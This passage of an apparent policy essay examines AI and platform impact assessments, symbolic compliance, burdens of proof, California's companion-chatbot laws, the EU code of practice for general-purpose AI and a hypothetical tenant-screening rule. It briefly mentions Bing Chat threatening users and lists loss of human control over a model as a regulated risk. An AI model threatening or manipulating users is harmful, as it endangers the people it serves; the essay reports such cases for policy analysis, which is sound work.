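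Liberties, EPD and ECNL are campaign groups that want stricter enforcement, but anyone can check their claims about what is missing from a public document. It is harder to infer what happened inside the companies. A platform might have redesigned a feature because of its assessment but described the change badly. The European Commission can also demand information that the public does not see.

Regulators share the blame. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that platforms have no official guidance on how to assess systemic risk, and that nearly all of them use different methods. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, published an overview of the first reports but declined to evaluate them or set benchmarks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically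 and draw on outside research. ECNL did see one improvement, which is that four of the five platforms now include a section on fundamental rights, but while the reports became better organized, their content did not improve much.

### Half a century of environmental assessment

Environmental impact statements have a much longer record. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe the standard argument for them, that they force a "hard look" at a project's effects. They also report the criticism that this argument ignores politics and assumes an unrealistic model of how officials make decisions.

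Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed studies of whether environmental impact statements had changed projects. In a Dutch study of 100 projects, assessment affected the design of 52 percent. In a British study of 40 planning decisions, developers modified 68 percent of the projects before or after publishing the statement. But most changes in the studies were modest. Cashmore and colleagues describe them as "fine tuning," with little effect on basic choices such as where to build.

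The British researchers asked planning officers what they would have decided without an assessment. Officers thought the decision would have been the opposite in only one case. In 47 percent of cases, they thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision. In the rest, they thought the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, for example by providing information for the conditions attached to a permit.

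These figures are rough because they rely mostly on participants' opinions. Cashmore and colleagues found signs that people overstate the influence of assessments when asked about it in general terms. On the other hand, the figures leave out harmful projects that developers never proposed because they knew an assessment would expose the harm. Some evidence suggests this happens, but plans that nobody submitted are very hard to count.

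Consultation seems to have less effect than its supporters hope. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* used software to compare draft and final impact statements for American water and energy projects, and found that the emphasis on different topics did not change substantially after the public commented. This method could miss an important change, since an agency might move a pipeline and still write about the same subjects in the same proportions.

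Individual cases show that consultation can change projects. For the Hoover Dam Bypass, a highway project in Arizona and Nevada, officials had dismissed some alternatives too quickly. According to NRDC's *Why Is the National Environmental Policy Act So Important?*, they later studied an alternative that environmental groups had proposed and added features in response to public comments. *NEPA Success Stories* describes a federal project that the Army Corps of Engineers withdrew and Congress then stopped funding. Defenders of the law chose these examples, so they don't show what usually happens.

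Assessment can also change an agency slowly, by changing whom it hires. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) gives the example of a dam-building agency staffed mainly by civil engineers. If the agency has to study a dam's effects on fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who are likely to care about fish and may argue for them in later projects. A welfare office that had to hire someone who understands statistical bias might change in a similar way.

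### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists have a theory of why organizations might assess their systems without changing them. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, but keep them separate from daily work. Lauren Edelman later applied this idea to American employment law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these helped workers, and some were mostly for show. Over time, judges came to treat their existence as evidence of compliance, an example of legal endogeneity.

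Edelman called the second kind symbolic compliance. It can occur in good faith, because the staff who write the policies may believe in them. It is most likely when a law is vague, when the organization helps define compliance, and when regulators check procedures because results are hard to observe. All three conditions are common in the regulation of AI's social harms.

The theory of symbolic compliance fits the platforms' reports best. The law left "systemic risk" vague, platforms invented their own methods, and regulators declined to set a standard. The reports then improved in format more than in content. Liberties and EPD add that Facebook's and Instagram's reports were nearly identical, although the two services have different users and features. But the same pattern could result from inexperience, because platforms had little guidance on what a good report looked like. If the reports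 are just as vague after the Commission issues clear instructions, symbolic compliance will be the more convincing explanation.

In Canada the evidence is mixed. The department published a complete form but withheld much of the evidence behind it, as the theory predicts. However, the peer review was genuine, and officers do make the refusals. The documents do not establish what the department would have built without the assessment, so it is unclear whether the assessment had any influence.

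Amsterdam is the clearest counterexample. It tested its own caseworkers for bias, gave its model to journalists and dropped the project, which a city that only wanted to look responsible would probably not have done. Parts of the process were closer to symbolic, however. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last updated in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes claims from before the pilot that the model was more accurate than staff and more even-handed on almost every sensitive characteristic. It does not mention the pilot's results, so readers cannot learn from it why the city stopped.

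Environmental statements have a limited effect. They alter the design of half of all projects, but officials almost never change their decisions because of them. Officials probably use the statements mainly to manage the effects of choices they have already made.

### Independent review, publication and the power to refuse

Defenders of impact assessment can accept most of this evidence and reply that the failures come from weak assessments. In their view, an assessment works if independent people review it, the public can read it, and someone has the power to reject the system. Metcalf and colleagues make a similar argument for an outside forum. The evidence that these conditions make assessments work is uneven.

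Independence alone does not seem to be enough. Canada's peer reviewers worked outside the immigration department, but they mainly examined the modeling and did not study how officers made decisions or what applicants went through. Deloitte approved Smart Check before the pilot exposed its problems. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to correct any deficiencies auditors find, which gives these audits more force than a peer review. Yet the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first audits, like the assessments, lacked detail about data, metrics and methods.

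Reviewers seem to find more when they can choose their own questions and test them on real data. The journalists in Amsterdam discovered the disadvantage to parents because they asked for results that the city had not calculated. They could not see individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The case is good evidence that access to data helps reviewers find problems, but it does not show whether agencies then fix them, because the city had stopped the pilot before the investigation came out.

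Publication has also had limited effect. It let researchers identify what was missing from Canada's assessment and the platforms' reports, but there is little sign that either has changed much as a result. In Rotterdam, by contrast, an investigation that found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers eventually led the city to suspend its model. The journalists examined the system itself rather than a summary written by officials. Publishing code and test results is therefore more promising than publishing a completed questionnaire, although one city's response is weak evidence for a general rule.

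The most visible effects come from the power to refuse a system. An alderman ended Smart Check, and a court ended SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts that the Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that SyRI violated the right to private and family life. But the court was applying human rights law, not reviewing an impact assessment, so the case is better evidence of the effect of enforceable rights than of assessments. Stopped systems also attract attention, and nobody has counted how often officials with the same power read a troubling assessment and approved the system anyway.

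It matters who has the power to decide. In Amsterdam, the people most exposed to the system could only advise, and a member of the government that had built it had the final decision. The city has since abolished the Participation Council under a 2024 decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Abolition was proposed two weeks after the pilot's end was announced, though nothing suggests the two were connected. A future project would have to find another way to hear from benefit recipients.

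The power to refuse is also easier to use before an agency has spent years on a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises American states to ask whether to use AI at all before they discuss how. The recommendation is untested, but Amsterdam's experience supports it. The Participation Council raised that question in its letter, before the first bias tests, when the city could have debated it with little disruption.

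No study has isolated the effect of any of these conditions, and they often occur together. Canada's rules may offer a way to do so because they require a peer review at level II but not at level I. Researchers could compare systems that score just above that boundary with those just below it, which should pose similar risks, and check which ones departments later changed or withdrew. But there are few systems, and officials who want to avoid a review can choose answers that keep the score down. An unusual cluster of scores just under the boundary would itself be a sign of symbolic compliance.

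## Deciding about harms that cannot yet be measured

Governments often have to make decisions about an AI system before anyone knows how much harm it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In the meantime, the burden of proof falls either on critics, to show that a system is harmful before a government restricts it, or on the developer, to show that it is safe enough before people use it.

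Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose researchers follow 2,000 teenagers for six months and give a random half of them a companion chatbot. At the end, 12 percent of the chatbot users and 10 percent of the others are severely lonely. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.7. If critics have to show that the chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, they fail because the true effect could be zero, and the chatbot stays on the market. If the company has to show that the increase is less than three points, it fails because the true increase could be larger, and the chatbot is kept off the market.

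### Why waiting for evidence favors some harms

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are much harder to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a language model makes openly hostile remarks about a group, and developers can train it to stop. Models with this training still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Lawmakers who act only on well-documented harms will therefore neglect this subtler bias.

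Companies also control much of the information. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outsiders could not learn from it. Casper and colleagues add that AI researchers mostly come from a few countries and often depend on technology companies for money. They may overlook less familiar harms, such as caste discrimination in India. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before the 1986 disaster.

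Casper and colleagues base their solution on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules will produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals for process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', which would discourage careless paperwork. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed let courts do this in February 2025.

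They argue convincingly that the evidence is biased, but process rules do not automatically correct that bias. A company that has to report on risks can limit its report to those it already knows how to measure. New York City, for example, requires hiring audits to compare applicants by sex and race but does not require comparisons by age or disability. To uncover a neglected harm, a rule has to name it or give outsiders enough access to look for it.

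### The costs of acting on weak evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for restraint in regulating AI, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A car insurer can estimate risk from millions of past accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable record for AI, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The benefits lost to a restriction are just as hard to estimate. They also hold that when reasonable people can dispute a belief, a government has no right to restrict anyone's freedom because of it. Their argument mainly concerns catastrophes, but the same principle applies to a ban on chatbots for lonely adults.

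An early rule can also put a poor classification into law. If legislators label all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk," they put software that reads scanned forms in the same category as software that makes decisions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a more general problem with putting the burden on whoever creates a risk. This idea, known as the precautionary principle, appears in weaker and stronger versions in international declarations. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration goes further and puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing an activity. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all," because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.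 If a ban on companion chatbots might leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to, the strong version forbids the ban as well as the chatbots.

Sunstein's objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which already limits precaution to cost-effective measures. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor "evidence-seeking policies," including required reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides therefore agree on many process rules and disagree mainly about restrictions.

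### California's rules for companion chatbots

California lawmakers faced this choice over children's use of companion chatbots. In 2025 they passed AB 1064, which would have put the burden on companies. The bill would have barred them from offering these chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

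That is a very heavy burden. If a company runs *n* independent test conversations without a single failure, it can be 95 percent confident only that:

$$\text{failure rate} < \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. The company would need three million such conversations to bring that figure down to one in a million, and even then it would not have shown that the chatbot cannot fail.

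Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, who he said need to learn to use AI safely. Instead he signed SB 243, which relies more on process. It requires companies to report on their safety protocols to the state's public health department, tell minors that they are talking to a machine and remind them to take breaks. It also has a substantive rule against sexually explicit material for minors.

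The dispute supports both arguments. Researchers have studied what chatbots say far more than how they affect teenagers' friendships, so a state that waited for proof would probably regulate how chatbots reply to users in crisis and leave slowly developing dependence for later, as Casper and colleagues predict. However, a near-total ban would have affected every child who used a companion chatbot, including any who benefited, and nobody knew how many did.

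It makes sense to require less evidence for a measure that burdens people little and is easy to reverse. A rule that a chatbot must not plead with a child to stay when the child says goodbye would take almost nothing away from users, so a plausible risk seems enough to justify it. Excluding all minors from the chatbot would require much stronger evidence, though still not certainty.

In September 2026 Newsom signed further bills to protect children online. They limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*) and penalize companies for harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). A session limit is more intrusive than a reminder to take a break but much less intrusive than a ban, and lawmakers can adjust it later. Penalties may do less about dependence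 that develops slowly, because somebody usually has to prove that the product caused the harm.

### How the EU's code combines numbers, judgment and process

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI combines numerical thresholds, qualitative review and impact assessment. It is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how these developers should handle "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models.

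#### Thresholds that open a review

Developers that sign the code run light tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a set amount of training computation or wider access for users. Depending on the results, they extend the assessment or start a full one. Like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, these triggers can be fairly rough because they lead only to a closer look.

A trigger fails if it is only weakly related to the harm. For example, users could become more dependent on a chatbot without any increase in its training computation. Rismani and colleagues describe measurement in safety engineering as feedback that lets people intervene when conditions drift toward harm. Users' daily hours with a chatbot would give more useful feedback about dependence than training computation would.

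#### Risk tiers and who sets them

For each systemic risk, a developer normally has to define tiers based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer then decides what level of risk is acceptable and justifies that decision. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may have to restrict or withdraw it.

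CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so they cannot simply loosen it when they want to release a model. Advocates of thresholds want this precommitment, but it does not resolve the objection that companies should not be the ones to make value judgments about other people's safety.

The code does little to involve the public in that judgment. It lists community consultations and interviews with laypeople among the ways to gather information about a risk, but a developer can use other methods. The developer must also describe whether outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it may answer that they don't. A regulator could instead publish a proposed limit and invite objections before adopting it, as the US nuclear regulator did with its safety goals. Companies can afford to send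 experts to such a consultation, so the regulator would probably have to pay ordinary users to take part.

#### Caution when a tier cannot be ruled out

The code requires a safety margin that allows for weak tests, unreliable safeguards and later improvements in a model. Suppose a model reaches a company's tier when the share of people who change their minds is 15 percentage points higher with its chatbot than with written arguments. The company's study finds a difference of 11 points, give or take 5. The true figure could be 16, so a cautious company would treat the model as having reached the tier. OpenAI's pause in its work on Astra was a similar precaution.

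This default gives companies a reason to produce better evidence. With four times as many participants, the margin of error would shrink to about 2.5 points, and the company could rule out the tier if the estimate stayed at 11. If critics carried the burden of proof instead, the company would benefit from a study too small to detect anything. But some social harms are so hard to measure that a company could almost never rule out a high tier under this default. It would then treat nearly every model as dangerous or choose a smaller margin, which the code allows.

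#### Monitoring and the duty to revisit

Before release, a developer must write down the conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, or something else seriously undermines the case, the developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and tendencies have not changed. That exception makes more sense for weapons risks than for emotional dependence, which can grow while the model stays the same. A major change in how people use the model should still lead to an update, but the developer has to notice the change first.

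The code will need revision too. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. They had assumed that the chapter's obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's computation threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the European Commission to update it or use other criteria. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of an overly broad threshold practically negligible when it leads only to paperwork such as registration. That seems right for a short form, but not for a full assessment with outside evaluators.

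### Which risks companies must assess

The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that gradually isolates its users through excessive friendliness might not meet this definition, because the effect is not obviously strategic.

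Companies must define measurable tiers for all four risks, even though researchers have not found a single good measure of manipulation. For any other systemic risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The code is therefore stricter about numbers for manipulation than for discrimination, which is usually easier to count.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and threats to democratic processes. But a company can decide that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. One of the main criteria for a systemic risk is that it should be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much older models also discriminate, so a company could argue that discrimination does not qualify.

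This arrangement was controversial during the drafting. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early versions of the code included violations of fundamental rights among the core risks, and the third draft moved them to a secondary category. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organization CDT, objected that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. Lawmakers who had negotiated the act complained in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that assessing such risks had become "entirely voluntary," which they said they had never intended. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that the draft mentioned these rights only for information and did not make them a starting point for investigation.

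The final text partly met these objections by requiring companies to draw on the wider list when they look for risks. The burden of proof is still unequal. A company has to show that its model is acceptable on the four named risks, but it has to do so for discrimination or damage to mental health only if somebody first persuades it that a systemic risk exists.

Casper and colleagues' argument only partly explains this division, because manipulation is on the mandatory list even though it is hard to measure. The focus on advanced capabilities probably explains more. That focus is reasonable for rules about the most advanced models, and other EU laws cover discrimination by employers and banks. Some of these employers and banks must also carry out an Article 27 assessment. But a bank cannot retrain the model it buys, so it may find a bias that only the developer can remove.

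### What incident records add and miss

The code's rules for reporting incidents cover fundamental rights. A company that learns its model was involved in a death normally has 10 days to report it. It has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The company must report these incidents even if it never identified the risk beforehand.

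MIT's incident tracker covers a wider range of cases because it uses the public AI Incident Database. It rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels. Three of these kinds, including psychological harm and harm to people's knowledge, were added to an older list of ten. Such records are particularly useful when people disagree about whether a harm is plausible, since one well-documented case can show that it happens.

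Incident records are much less useful for estimating how common a harm is. The database relies on voluntary submissions, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its incidents come from news reports, so journalists' interests influence what it contains. Suppose it lists 40 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in one year and 80 in the next. If three times as many people used chatbots in the second year, reported cases per user fell by a third. If journalists also became more interested in the subject, the true rate might have fallen further.

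A low rating can also be misleading, because MIT's "negligible" level includes incidents for which nobody reported any harm of that type. A news story about a wrongful arrest may not mention what happened to the person's mental health.

MIT's scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation, so it would also miss a gradual loss of trust in newspapers. Governments can still strengthen the institutions at risk without proving which company did the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and give support for a free press as one example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures later.

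### Rules for a tenant-screening system

Suppose a city wants to regulate software that helps landlords choose tenants. A vendor collects each applicant's credit history and court records, produces a report and recommends whether to accept the person. The city could divide the possible harms as follows.

| Harm | Rule |
|---|---|
| A report contains someone else's court record | Fixed limit: at most 1 in 1,000 reports |
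| The software rejects some groups more often | Review if one group's approval rate is below 0.8 times another's, or its rejection rate is more than 1.5 times as high |
| People stop looking for better housing, or neighborhoods become more segregated | Duty to consult and explain |

A fixed limit suits mistaken records because everyone agrees that they are errors, auditors can check them against court files, and the vendor can prevent many of them by matching birth dates as well as names. The vendor should have to prove that it meets the limit. By the formula above, it could do so with a random sample of 3,000 reports that contained no such errors. The limit is still a value judgment. If the vendor produces 200,000 reports a year, the limit would allow 200 people to be confused with somebody else, so the city should consult tenants and landlords before setting it.

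Like any limit on an average, this one could hide errors that fall mostly on a few people, in this case applicants with very common surnames. The city could apply the limit to those applicants separately, but the limit would still miss records that are accurate yet misleading, such as an eviction case that the tenant won.

Unequal rejection rates should lead to a review rather than an automatic penalty, because the groups may differ in income or rental history, and the ratio does not show whether the software's criteria predict unpaid rent. Reviewers would ask the same questions about those criteria as about a hiring test. The trigger includes rejection rates because, as in hiring, when the software accepts most applicants, approval ratios can look fine even if rejection rates are unequal.

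The city could also open a review whenever it can't rule out that a ratio has crossed its limit. If the vendor approves 40 of 50 applicants from one group and 38 of 50 from another, the approval ratio is 0.95, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.17, so the city would open a review. With the same rates and 1,000 applicants per group, the interval would be about 0.91 to 1.00, and the rejection ratio would also stay clear of its limit. The rule gives vendors a reason to collect good data, but it puts small vendors under more scrutiny than large ones, so the city might let them combine several years of results.

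The review trigger has two other likely weaknesses. Landlords may not record applicants' race, so the vendor would have to estimate it from names and addresses and would make some mistakes. The vendor could also adjust its software until the ratios were just inside the limits. Occasional reviews of randomly chosen vendors would discourage this.

It would be premature to set even a rough trigger for people who stop applying, because they leave no application to count, and changes in neighborhoods take years and have many causes, including rents. The city could require the vendor and large landlords to meet tenants' groups and rejected applicants every year, publish the objections they hear, and answer the serious ones in writing. It could also require landlords to tell each rejected applicant which facts counted against them. These requirements may reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure.

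They could also become a formality, since a landlord can listen and change nothing. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare software after the Participation Council asked it to stop. For the landlords' software, the city could say in advance what evidence would lead to a stricter rule, such as a survey in which more than 10 percent of renters say they have stopped applying for some homes because they expect the software to reject them. It could also make permission to use the software expire after three years unless the city council votes to renew it. By then many landlords may depend on the software, so the city would need to pay for the first survey before they start using it.
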